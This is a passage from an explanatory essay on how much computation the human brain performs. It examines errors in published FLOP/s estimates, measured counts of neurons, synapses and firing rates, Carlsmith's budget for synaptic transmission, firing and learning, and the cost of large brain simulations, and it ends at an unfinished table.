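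These simulations are far from modeling a whole brain, since the most thorough set, with 221,551 runs, used only five neurons. Ma and Guo write that their architecture is not well suited to floating-point operations and that the brain needs a different measure. They argue that the estimate is reasonable because the minimum power it implies, 2.37 watts, is just below the roughly 3 watts that the brain uses for computing and communication. This comparison shows only that the estimate is physically possible, which would also be true of any lower estimate.

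In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) adopted an existing value of 10^16 FLOP/s per brain to make it easier to picture how much machine thought a civilisation could power. At the efficiency he assumes for current AI hardware, the world's entire energy supply would support 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, or two billion brains. He gives the published range as 10^15 to 10^17 and cites Sandberg and Bostrom as one of two sources for it, although their table runs from 10^15 to 10^43. At their level 5 estimate of 10^22 FLOP/s, in the middle of the range the workshop favoured, the same energy would support 2,000 brains. Sharma does describe his brain figure as a rough yardstick, uncertain by at least a factor of ten either way.

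### How errors spread

Some published estimates contain mistakes. In 1990 Carver Mead, a pioneer of brain-inspired chips, wrote that the brain has 10^16 synapses, each receiving about ten pulses per second, and that it performs 10^16 operations per second. Carlsmith noticed that multiplying these inputs gives 10^17. If Mead meant 10^15 synapses, the number Merkle had given the year before, his result is correct and only the synapse count is wrong.

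Mead divided the brain's power by his result and concluded that even the best digital technology he could foresee would use ten million times more energy per operation than the brain. Stanford University's *Our Technology*, a page from a laboratory that develops such chips, presents the ten-million figure as a prediction that came true. If the brain performed 10^17 operations per second on the same power, the factor would be a hundred million.

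Sandberg and Bostrom's table contains a similar slip. At level 4, 10^15 connections × 10 FLOPs × 10^3 updates comes to 10^19, but they printed 10^18, and AI Impacts repeats that figure. Sandberg and Bostrom were not aiming for precision, because a tenfold increase in the requirement delayed their forecast by only about five years. Thagard makes a larger error in the passage that Carlsmith quotes, where he multiplies a billion by 100 billion and gets 10^17 instead of 10^20.

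Other errors come from copying. In *An Upper Bound on the Number of Discrete States*, Borresen and O'Brien (2019) multiply 8.6 × 10^12 neurons by a maximum firing rate of 300 Hz to get 2.58 × 10^15 operations per second. The paper they cite for the number of neurons reports 86 billion (8.6 × 10^10), so their result should be 2.58 × 10^13. They also use the inflated count in their main calculation, of how many different states a brain could be in. They write that about 10% of brain cells are neurons, although the cited paper's title says that neurons and other cells are equally numerous.

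Sharma cites a study by Bartol and colleagues for the claim that a synapse has roughly 4.7 distinguishable states, but their figure was 4.7 bits, or about 26 states (2^4.7). The mistake concerns memory and doesn't affect his estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s. However, a synapse with 4.7 states would store only about 2.2 bits, less than half of what Bartol and colleagues reported.

The meaning of an estimate can also change when a later paper cites it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, proposed limiting an AI system's hardware to roughly human capacity. They cite Bostrom's 10^17 as the most operations per second the brain could use, but Bostrom had multiplied typical values and did not present the result as a maximum. In the same paragraph, they report Moravec's figure for the whole brain as 100 million instructions per second, or 10^8. Carlsmith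 gives Moravec's figure as 10^14, a million times higher. The two limits Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite therefore differ by a factor of a billion, and a machine held to the lower one would be slower than an ordinary phone.

Such errors are hard to spot because published estimates vary so widely that almost any result looks normal. Borresen and O'Brien's mistaken figure of 2.58 × 10^15 is closer to most other estimates than the correct product is.

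### Where the spread comes from

The table below lists the main estimates in order of date. The units differ, and only some of the results are in FLOP/s.

| Year | Author | What the author counted | Inputs | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | von Neumann | Input to nerve cells | 10^10 cells × 14 bits/s | 1.4 × 10^11 bits |
| 1989 | Merkle | Synaptic events | 10^15 synapses × 10 Hz | 10^16 operations |
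| 1989 | Merkle | Energy for nerve impulses | 10 W ÷ 5 × 10^-15 J per mm | 2 × 10^15 operations |
| 1990 | Mead | Synaptic events | 10^16 synapses × 10 Hz | 10^16 operations (product is 10^17) |
| 1996 | Freitas | 64-bit words | 10^10 neurons × 10^3 synapses × 10 Hz ÷ 64 | about 10^12 FLOP |
| 1998 | Bostrom | Bits through synapses | 10^11 neurons × 5 × 10^3 synapses × 100 Hz × 5 bits | 10^17 operations |
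| 1999 | Kurzweil | Calculations by connections | 10^14 connections × 200 | 2 × 10^16 calculations |
| 2002 | Thagard | Proteins as processors | 10^9 proteins × 10^11 neurons | 10^21 calculations |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Synaptic events, with dendrites | 10^16 events × 10^3 | 10^19 calculations (upper bound) |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Items in a model at eight levels | Items × FLOPs × updates | 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP |
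| 2010 | Sarpeshkar | Synaptic events, learning and firing | 2.4 × 10^14 synapses × 5 Hz × about 50 | 6 × 10^16 FLOP (lower bound) |
| 2012 | Martins and colleagues | Bits in spikes, by type of neuron | 4.3 × 10^15 spikes × about 13 bits | 5.5 × 10^16 bits |
| 2015 | Dettmers | Synapses, dendrites and other mechanisms | Separate allowances for each | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 2017 | Tegmark | Synaptic events | 10^11 neurons × 10^4 connections × 1 Hz | 10^15 FLOP |
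| 2019 | Borresen and O'Brien | Spikes | 8.6 × 10^12 neurons × 300 Hz | 2.58 × 10^15 operations (should be 10^13) |
| 2020 | Carlsmith | Survey of methods and experts | Several methods | 10^15 FLOP, more likely than not enough |
| 2025 | Ma and Guo | Spikes or usable memory | Model of neurons on a sphere | 1.7 or 6.2 × 10^18 FLOP (maximum) |
| 2026 | Sharma | Reused estimate | Earlier reviews | 10^16 FLOP |

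Freitas and Bostrom used the same method two years apart, but before rounding their results differ by a factor of 160,000. Bostrom assumed ten times as many neurons, five times as many synapses per neuron, and ten times the firing rate, which together account for a factor of 500. The remaining factor of 320, more than a third of the gap in orders of magnitude, comes from how they converted bits into operations, not from their biological assumptions.

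Estimates based on synaptic events assume firing rates from 1 Hz (Tegmark) to 200 Hz (Kurzweil) and synapse counts from 10^13 (Freitas) to 10^15 (Merkle), excluding Mead's doubtful 10^16. Together, these two ranges span a factor of 20,000, which better measurements of the brain can reduce. The estimates also assume different amounts of computation per event, from one operation (Merkle) to 1,000 (Kurzweil in 2005), and more accurate synapse counts would not help to choose between these figures.

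The level of detail matters far more than any of these. From level 3 to level 10, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates grow by 28 orders of magnitude. Twelve of these orders come from tracking more items, thirteen from updating them more often, and only three from doing more arithmetic at each update.

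## Measured counts of neurons, synapses and firing rates

The number of synaptic events per second depends on how many synapses the brain has and how often the neurons that feed them fire. Nobody can count every cell or synapse in a human brain, or record more than a tiny fraction of its neurons at once, so researchers extrapolate whole-brain figures from samples. The samples are good for neuron counts, small for synapse counts and badly skewed for firing rates.

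### Counting neurons

For decades, textbooks reported that the brain has 100 billion neurons, the figure that Bostrom and Tegmark used. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, recounts how published estimates ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, then settled on 100 billion around 1991 without any clear study to support it.

Anatomists have two main ways to get better counts. The first is stereology, which estimates the number of objects in a solid from small samples of known size. The anatomist slices the brain, picks slices at regular intervals from a random starting point, and examines small, evenly spaced areas of each under a microscope. Focusing up and down through the slice extends each area into a box. The anatomist counts cells that touch certain faces of the box but not cells that touch the others, so no cell would be counted twice if the boxes filled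 the whole brain.

Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, give the sampling fractions for four brains. In one of them they sampled 0.5% of the slices, 0.002% of the area of those slices and 38% of their thickness, and found 325 neurons:

325 ÷ (0.005 × 0.00002 × 0.38) ≈ 8.6 × 10^9 neurons

Doubling this for the two hemispheres gives their total of 17 billion, which excludes the cerebellum, a separate structure at the back of the brain. A larger study they review covered the neocortex (nearly all of the brain's folded outer layer) in 94 Danish people. Men averaged 23 billion neurons and women 19 billion, but individuals ranged from 14.7 to 32 billion.

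The other method, the isotropic fractionator, destroys the tissue. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, a study of carnivores, describes the steps. Researchers dissolve the tissue in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei intact, and shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread. They count the nuclei in small samples using a dye that marks DNA. A second stain marks NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons, and shows what fraction of the nuclei came from neurons. Some types of neuron lack NeuN, but they are too few to affect the total much. The method is quick, but it loses all information about where each cell was. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* reports that the isotropic fractionator and stereology gave matching results for the visual cortex of the same chimpanzee.

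Frederico Azevedo and colleagues used the fractionator in 2009 to obtain the figure that most authors now quote, 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons. They studied four brains, from men aged 50, 51, 54 and 71 who had shown no cognitive impairment. The 8.1 billion is the standard deviation, which measures how much the four brains differed from one another, not how close their average is to the average for all men.

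Goriely, a mathematician, calculated the uncertainty in the average neuron count for men. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, here 8.1 billion ÷ √4, or about 4 billion. With only four brains, a 95% confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way, so the average could lie between 73 and 99 billion neurons.

Roberto Lent's group later used the same technique on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67.3 billion neurons, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. This interval does not overlap with the one for the men, and Goriely finds no convincing reason why. The men's brains were heavier, but among the five women the second-heaviest brain had the fewest neurons and the second-lightest had the most. The women were older, but normal ageing seems to remove few neurons from the cortex. Undetected differences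 in laboratory procedure might also explain the gap.

Lent, one of Azevedo's co-authors, replied in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He defends the small sample by pointing to the difficulty of post-mortem work on human brains, though he too recommends using such numbers cautiously. Goriely seems right that four brains are too few to support a figure as exact as 86 billion. For estimates of computation, however, 61 and 99 billion differ only by a factor of 1.6, which is negligible compared with the other uncertainties.

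Stereological counts differ from fractionator counts by about as much. Walløe and colleagues cite a count in 19 men of 109 billion granule cells, the smallest and most common neurons of the cerebellum. Adding the neurons of the neocortex brings the total to about 130 billion.

### Most neurons are in the cerebellum

Azevedo counted 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum. That is 80% of the brain's neurons in 10% of its mass, according to BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements. The cerebral cortex has 82% of the mass but only 19% of the neurons, about 16 billion.

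The cerebellum's 69 billion granule cells add little to the brain's synapse count, because each receives only about four excitatory inputs, for a total of about 3 × 10^11. They send their output mainly to Purkinje cells, which have perhaps 200,000 synapses each. There are only about 28 million Purkinje cells, so they add around 6 × 10^12 synapses. Even several times this total would be small compared with the roughly 10^14 synapses in the cortex.

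Multiplying all the brain's neurons by a typical number of synapses for a cortical neuron therefore overestimates the number of synapses. At 7,000 synapses each, the brain's 86 billion neurons would have 6 × 10^14 synapses, while the 16 billion in the cortex would have 1.1 × 10^14. The cerebellum does matter in models that, like Carlsmith's, include computation for each neuron as well as for each synapse. If every neuron were assigned the same amount, the cerebellum would account for four-fifths of the per-neuron computation.

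### Counting synapses

The gap at a synapse is too narrow for an ordinary light microscope to resolve, so the most detailed counts use electron microscopy. Researchers stain a piece of brain with heavy metals, set it in resin, cut it into slices a few hundred atoms thick and photograph each one. Software aligns the pictures and traces each cell from slice to slice. Other software, trained on examples that people have marked, searches for synapses by the features on their two sides.

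Finding synapses by hand is impractical for large volumes. According to *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics*, a person takes about 0.1 hours to search images of one cubic micrometre of tissue for synapses. At that rate, a cubic millimetre, which is a billion times larger, would take 100 million hours, or about 50,000 years of full-time work.

*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest human sample of this kind. A surgeon had removed a piece of healthy-looking temporal cortex from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The team cut a slab of it, 0.17 millimetres thick, into 5,019 slices. The images take up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) and cover 1.05 cubic millimetres of tissue containing 57,180 cells, including 16,087 neurons.

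The software detected 149.9 million synapses. People then checked a selection of axons and found that it had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses and 35% of the inhibitory ones, and that about 3% of its detections were false. It had also labeled some excitatory synapses as inhibitory and vice versa. After correcting for these errors, the team estimated 102.5 million excitatory and 50.3 million inhibitory synapses, 152.8 million in all. The corrections hardly changed the total but raised the inhibitory share from about a quarter to a third. The team could not rule out that epilepsy or its treatment had subtly affected the tissue.

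Some pairs of neurons share many synapses. One axon made 53 synapses on a single neighbouring cell, although most of its targets received only one. A model that combined all the synapses between two cells into one weight would need somewhat fewer weights, but the reduction would be far less than tenfold.

The MICrONS Consortium (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, used electron microscopy to map a similar volume from one mouse, measuring 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 millimetres. The volume contains more than 200,000 cells, including 84,035 neurons that the consortium has separated from their neighbours. Software detected 524 million synapses. A check against 8,611 synapses identified by people showed that 96% of the software's detections were real and that it found 89% of the real synapses. Correcting for both errors gives about 600 million synapses per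 cubic millimetre, four times the density of the human sample.

Shapson-Coe and colleagues put the density of neurons in mouse association cortex at nearly ten times what they found in the human tissue, so each human neuron has more synapses than a mouse neuron.

### From a cubic millimetre to the whole cortex

A map of the whole human cortex on this scale is still far off. *On human nanoscale synaptome* calculates that 500 cubic millimetres, imaged like the mouse sample, would need an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of storage, and the human cortex is about a thousand times larger. Any total for the whole brain must therefore be extrapolated from a small sample.

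The volumes of the four lobes of a man's neocortex, as Walløe and colleagues give them, add up to 514 cubic centimetres, or 514,000 cubic millimetres. The human sample has 152.8 million synapses in 1.05 cubic millimetres, so:

1.46 × 10^8 synapses per mm³ × 5.14 × 10^5 mm³ = 7.5 × 10^13 synapses

The sample is about one part in 500,000 of the cortex, and there are reasons to think this answer is too low. The slab includes some white matter, the tissue under the cortex, which is mostly axons and has few synapses. At the slab's density of neurons, the entire neocortex would have only 8 billion, well under half of what stereology finds. Differences in method may explain part of this. Tissue shrinks during preparation, so combining one laboratory's densities with another's volumes can cause errors. But the region may really be sparse. In *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory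 and human temporal cortex*, Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026) labelled every nucleus in small blocks of human temporal cortex. One block they describe contained 62 neurons in 0.003 cubic millimetres, or about 20,000 per cubic millimetre. This is much closer to the 16,000 of Shapson-Coe and colleagues than to the roughly 45,000 that stereology implies for the whole neocortex.

Scaling by neuron count avoids the problem of density. The sample has about 9,500 synapses per neuron. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies that found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons in the cortex. Multiplying by 9,500 gives 1.0 × 10^14 to 2.0 × 10^14 synapses. In a 2001 stereological study of five young men, Yong Tang and colleagues estimated 1.64 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex, which is in the upper part of this range.

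Higher totals need assumptions that the human sample does not support. Applying the mouse density to the human cortex gives 3 × 10^14 synapses. *SynEM* uses a rounder figure for the mouse, a billion synapses per cubic millimetre, which would give 5 × 10^14. The 10^15 that Merkle used would require about 10,000 synapses on every neuron in the brain, including the granule cells. The usual range of 10^14 to 10^15 is safe, but the measurements support the lower end.

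### Recording firing rates

Most recordings of single neurons use a fine electrode that sits between cells and picks up the voltage from nearby spikes. Software sorts the spikes by shape and assigns each shape to a different neuron. In people, such recordings come mainly from patients who already need electrodes in the brain, usually because of epilepsy.

An electrode of this kind detects a neuron only when the neuron fires, so it tends to miss neurons that rarely fire. Experimenters add to this bias by moving the electrode until they find an active cell, and the software needs a fair number of spikes before it can recognise their shape. Shy Shoham and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that recordings report far fewer neurons than lie within the electrode's range, which suggests that most neurons are nearly silent most of the time. If an electrode can detect spikes from a tenth of a millimetre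 away, more than 60 neurons would be in range at the density of the human tissue sample, but a typical recording picks out only a handful.

This bias matters because firing rates vary widely between neurons. Suppose nine neurons fire at 0.1 Hz and one fires at 10 Hz. The number of synaptic events depends on their average rate, which is 1.09 Hz. An electrode that detects only the busy neuron would give 10 Hz, about nine times the average. Leaving that neuron out would give 0.1 Hz, which is the typical neuron's rate but less than a tenth of the average.

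In 2008 Tomáš Hromádka and colleagues recorded neurons in the auditory cortex of awake rats. They attached a glass pipette to each neuron so they could record it whether or not it was active, which avoided much of the bias toward active cells. Firing rates followed a roughly lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms formed a bell curve. Most neurons fired slowly and a few fired very fast. Typically fewer than 5% exceeded 20 Hz at any moment, even while the rats were hearing sounds.

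Calcium imaging can cover many more neurons. The MICrONS Consortium used it to follow about 75,900 neurons in its mouse before slicing the brain. But calcium imaging records the changing brightness of a protein that responds to calcium, so researchers must estimate the number of spikes from the brightness.

### How energy limits the average rate

Peter Lennie found a way around the sampling problem in 2003. The energy supply of the cortex is fairly well known, so he could calculate how many spikes it can afford without recording from any neurons. He measured energy in molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells use. By his estimate the human cortex uses 3.4 × 10^21 of them per minute, or 5.7 × 10^19 per second. About 13% of this pays for spikes and their effects at synapses. Each spike costs 2.4 × 10^9 molecules, and he assumed 1.9 × 10^10 neurons:

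5.7 × 10^19 × 0.13 ÷ (2.4 × 10^9) = 3.1 × 10^9 spikes per second

3.1 × 10^9 spikes per second ÷ 1.9 × 10^10 neurons = 0.16 Hz

The average cortical neuron, on this calculation, fires about once every six seconds. With generous assumptions the result rises to 0.94 Hz.

The weakest input is the energy used per spike, which Lennie had to scale up from measurements on rodents. If each spike uses half as much energy, the same supply supports twice as many spikes. Still, the calculation is hard to reconcile with much higher firing rates. On Lennie's figures, a cortex that used all its energy on spikes, leaving none for maintaining its cells, would average only 1.2 Hz. To reach 10 Hz, each spike would also have to use only an eighth of the energy he estimated.

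Many of the published estimates nevertheless assume average rates between 10 and 200 Hz. Even 10 Hz is probably at least ten times too high as an average for the whole cortex. Individual neurons do fire this fast when active, and electrodes tend to find these active neurons. Merkle's own energy calculation also implied a low average rate, since 2 × 10^15 operations per second spread over his 10^15 synapses is only 2 Hz.

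Lennie's limit applies only to the cortex. Purkinje cells in the cerebellum fire tens of times per second even without input, but they are too few to change the brain's average firing rate.

### Synaptic events per second

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* multiplies 1.8–3.2 × 10^14 synapses by an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which gives 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 synaptic events per second. This assumes that the average rate per synapse equals the average rate per neuron, which would be false if busy neurons had more or fewer outgoing synapses than average. In the example of ten neurons, giving the busy one twice as many synapses as each of the others would raise the average rate per synapse from 1.09 to 1.9 Hz.

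Wider limits for the number of synapses give a range of 10^13 to 10^15 events per second. The top of the range assumes 10^15 synapses and an average firing rate of 1 Hz. Both values are as high as the evidence allows, so a figure near 10^14 is more likely. Merkle's inputs give 10^16 events per second and Bostrom's give 5 × 10^16, which are 10 and 50 times the top of this range.

| Quantity | Low | Central | High |
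|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 6 × 10^10 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 1.3 × 10^11 |
| Neurons in the cortex | 1.0 × 10^10 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 2.1 × 10^10 |
| Synapses | 10^14 | 2 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Average firing rate | 0.1 Hz | 0.5 Hz | 1 Hz |
| Synaptic events per second (synapses × rate) | 10^13 | 10^14 | 10^15 |

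## Estimates from synaptic events and the cost of brain simulations

The brain's 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second become an estimate in FLOP/s only when someone decides how much arithmetic each event needs and what else a computer has to work out. Carlsmith bases both decisions on the signals that pass between cells. A process inside a neuron can affect task performance only by changing what the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that turns the same inputs into the same outputs can leave everything else out. His mechanistic estimate has three main parts:

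total FLOP/s = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning

He also considers glia, neuromodulators and other signals, but expects them to add little.

### Synaptic transmission

The least demanding model uses one FLOP per synaptic event, for a single addition. Artificial neural networks usually use two, because they multiply each weight by the sending unit's activity before adding the result. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the multiplier would always be one or zero, and a program can skip the multiplication. The addition doesn't need much precision. The neuroscientist Christof Koch puts the resolution of the membrane potential at 6 to 7 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough.

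Real synapses are also unreliable. The chance that a spike releases any neurotransmitter ranges from below 10% to above 90%, depending on the synapse. Picking a random number takes little compute, and most network models leave this randomness out. Erik De Schutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, thought it an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in more complicated ways.

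The high end of the budget allows for what happens after a spike arrives. Ion channels at the synapse open and then close over many milliseconds, so the synapse's conductance (how easily ions flow through it) rises and falls. The timing can determine whether two inputs overlap enough to make the neuron fire. Sarpeshkar assumed that computing this response over 20 milliseconds takes at least 40 FLOPs per spike. Two experts thought that modellers could summarise conductances simply or ignore them, but Carlsmith allows 100 FLOPs, which covers Sarpeshkar's figure and leaves a margin for whatever else the simple model omits:

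Low: 10^13 events per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

High: 10^15 events per second × 100 FLOPs = 10^17 FLOP/s

Uncertainty about the number of events and uncertainty about the arithmetic each account for half of this range, in orders of magnitude. Of the 100 FLOPs, 40 have a stated purpose, and the other 60 reflect a judgement about how much to allow for the unknown.

### Firing decisions

The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but most models update every neuron at each time step, a thousand or more times per second, while the average synapse receives a spike at most once per second. A simulation therefore has roughly as many neuron updates as synaptic events.

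The simplest common model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, a point neuron whose membrane potential V follows one equation:

C dV/dt = −g(V − E) + I

Here, I is the input current, E is the resting potential, g is how easily charge leaks out through the membrane, and C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge. When V reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and the program resets V. In a 2004 comparison of neuron models, Izhikevich estimated that models of this type require roughly 5 to 13 FLOPs per millisecond.

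The basic version cannot reproduce some common behaviour, such as a neuron firing more and more slowly under a steady input. Izhikevich's own model can, because it adds a second variable, u, that tracks the cell's recovery:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

Changing a, b, and the two constants that set the reset after a spike lets the model reproduce the firing patterns of different kinds of neuron. The model requires 13 FLOPs per millisecond.

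The Hodgkin–Huxley model, from the 1950s, is closer to the biology. It calculates how sodium and potassium channels open and close as the voltage changes. Izhikevich estimated that simulating it takes 120 FLOPs for every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, assuming that each exponential takes ten operations.

At the other extreme are the threshold units of artificial neural networks, which output zero if their total input is below a threshold and otherwise pass on the excess. Carlsmith allows one FLOP for each update of such a unit and one update every 10 milliseconds. He rounds the number of neurons to 10^11:

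| Model | FLOPs per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1,000 | 13,000 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 | 10,000 | 1,200,000 | 1.2 × 10^17 |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model requires 12,000 times as much computation as the threshold unit, because it does 120 times as much arithmetic per update and updates 100 times as often.

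The choice of time step could greatly raise or lower these estimates. Christiano suggested collecting a neuron's inputs over several steps and then computing all its spikes for that period at once. Sarpeshkar counted only one millisecond of the Hodgkin–Huxley model per spike, which at his firing rate of 5 Hz takes 200 times less computation than running the model continuously. However, David Hansel and colleagues found in 1998 that, with standard numerical methods, large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronised correctly only with very short time steps. Simulating the neurons with a step of 0.001 milliseconds would take a thousand times as much computation as with a step of one millisecond.

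Carlsmith thinks that a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron is more detailed than task performance requires, and suspects that most computational neuroscientists with a view on the matter would agree. Christiano, arguing from computer science, found it hard to name any useful function that the extra detail of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations helps them perform better than simpler units. Detailed models of dendrites can require thousands of times more computation than Hodgkin–Huxley models, and judging whether the brain's tasks need them depends on evidence from single neurons.

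### Learning

Learning a new task is itself something the brain does, so the budget has to include it.

Some of the physical changes involved are too rare to add much to the total. In adult mice, 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps that hold most excitatory synapses, appear or disappear over two weeks. If 5% of the synapses in a human brain with 2 × 10^14 synapses changed every two weeks, about 8 million would change per second. Even if each change took a million FLOPs to simulate, together they would take about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than the lowest estimate for synaptic transmission.

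Synaptic weights change much more often, and the compute required depends on the update rule. Hebbian rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, sometimes together with a reward signal. They take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, measures the error in the network's output and works backwards to find how much each weight contributed. The backward calculation takes about as much computation as the forward one, so a learning network needs about twice as much in total as a static one. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain could do anything like this, but three of the experts Carlsmith consulted favoured an estimate in this range for the computation that learning requires.

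Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a more elaborate model of the synapse in 2016. Synapses that change easily soon lose old memories, but making them resist change slows learning. Their model gives each synapse several linked variables, some of which change quickly and others slowly, so that it can store new information without erasing the old. Carlsmith guesses that this multiplies the computation a network needs by 2 to 30. The lower figure comes from Christos Kaplanis and colleagues, who added 30 variables per synapse to a learning program and found that it took 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

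Carlsmith concludes that learning probably needs no more than 100 FLOPs per synaptic event, and possibly less than one, but he calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate. Neuroscientists have no agreed model of how the brain learns, and brains still outperform artificial systems in some ways. Konrad Kording suggested that neurons might also learn by adjusting their ion channels, which far outnumber synapses. Whether a more complex model of learning fits within the budget also depends on the baseline estimate. A thirtyfold increase for Benna and Fusi's synapse model raises 10^13 FLOP/s to 3 × 10^14, which fits easily, but raises 10^17 to 3 × 10^18, which does not fit.

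The three parts add up to between about 2 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith rounds to 10^13 to 10^17. The parts have similar ranges because he did not derive them independently. He started with one FLOP per synaptic event and then checked how many complications a 10- to 100-fold margin would cover, so the similarity is not evidence that the total is right.

### Events or time steps

The budgets for synaptic transmission and learning charge for a synapse only when a spike arrives. At 0.1 to 1 Hz, the average synapse receives nothing in at least 999 of every 1,000 one-millisecond steps. Charging one FLOP per synapse at every step instead gives:

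10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 1,000 steps per second × 1 FLOP = 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s

The lowest possible range based on time steps therefore starts at the top of the range based on events. Using Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOPs at every step would raise the time-step range to between 4 × 10^18 and 4 × 10^19. The neuroscientist Henry Markram also counted time steps in a 2018 talk, as Sandberg and Bostrom had.

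A program can skip time steps without spikes if nothing changes at the synapse between spikes, because it would only be adding zeros. Today's chips often process the zeros anyway, but Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem that has little to do with how much computation the brain needs.

Some changes between spikes take little computation to simulate. In the human-scale simulation that Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe in *Digital Twin Brain*, the effect of each spike fades exponentially. The effects fade at the same rate for all synapses of one chemical type on a neuron, so the program keeps a single running total for them and reduces it once per time step. This takes one update per neuron for each synapse type, instead of one for every synapse.

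The shortcut fails if each synapse keeps changing separately, for example because learning depends on its recent calcium level. Learning rules based on exact spike timing must distinguish intervals of a few milliseconds, and a model of the underlying chemistry might have to update every synapse that often. The case for counting computation per synaptic event is therefore strong for simple transmission but weaker for learning.

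Simulating some neurons may require even shorter time steps. Cells in the owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds between the two ears. Using steps of that length for every synapse would raise the estimate by another factor of 100, to between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s. But such precision may be rare, or it may come from combining many less precise inputs.

The estimate could also be too low for other reasons. An average firing rate of 10 Hz would raise it tenfold, and complicated chemistry inside the cell could raise it by much more. De Schutter argued that evolution works by adding complexity, which makes it risky to assume that simple models are enough. These reasons for a higher figure are not independent, so having many of them does not mean that at least one must be correct. If synapses turn out to be simple, dendrites probably will too, and experts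 who simplify one part of the neuron tend to simplify the others.

### Reasons for a smaller budget

The brain may use many neurons to represent a few variables. Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar (2017) describe evidence that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. If those ten numbers capture everything the network contributes, a computer could calculate them directly and ignore the individual cells. Carlsmith thinks this could greatly reduce the computation needed, and he would have investigated it first if he had had more time.

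However, a few dimensions can describe most of a system's activity without being enough to run it, as with the six signals that Jonas and Kording extracted from a microprocessor. Recordings also cover a limited range of behaviour, and an animal doing something simple may use only a few of the patterns its neurons can produce.

The brain also evolved under limits that engineers do not share. It had to fit inside a skull, grow from a single cell and develop from a genome of about 10^10 bits, which is far too small to specify 10^14 connections individually. Much of its structure may exist to cope with these limits. An engineer who understood the design could leave that structure out, but nobody understands it well enough to say how much computation this would save. The transistor count for the V100 shows only that the saving could be large.

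Cases of people with missing brain tissue do little to lower the estimate. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and some reports describe only mild effects on their intelligence. In a study of 71 patients who had one hemisphere removed or disconnected to stop severe seizures, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 patients with comparison data. But the estimate has to cover everything a brain can do, including calligraphy and surgery, and excluding even half of the brain would only halve it.

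### What simulations have cost

Simulations of large networks show how much computing power some of these models need in practice. Lu and colleagues list the size and speed of the main simulations. In 2009, Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues at IBM simulated 1.6 billion neurons, with connections based on the visual cortex of a cat. They updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when spikes arrived. The program ran 643 times slower than real time for each hertz of average firing rate, or about 12,000 times slower at the 19 Hz listed for the run. They projected that simulating a human brain in real time would need more than 10^18 FLOP/s.

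In 2013 a network of similar size ran on 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer (a node is one of the small computers that make up a supercomputer). Simulating one second of brain activity took 41 minutes. A later network on the same machine was three times as large and took about five minutes to simulate one second.

Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired at about 7 Hz, and 119 seconds at 30 Hz.

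In the largest run so far, described in *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, ran smaller networks but kept a record of every synapse. They project that JUPITER, a European supercomputer capable of about 10^18 FLOP/s, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as in a human cortex, but they have not run a network of that size.

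Other researchers have simulated fewer neurons in more detail. In 2025 a team that included the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation used biophysical models of 9 million neurons, which represent the electrical behaviour of each cell's membrane and branches.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Times slower than real time |
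|---|---|---|---|---|---|
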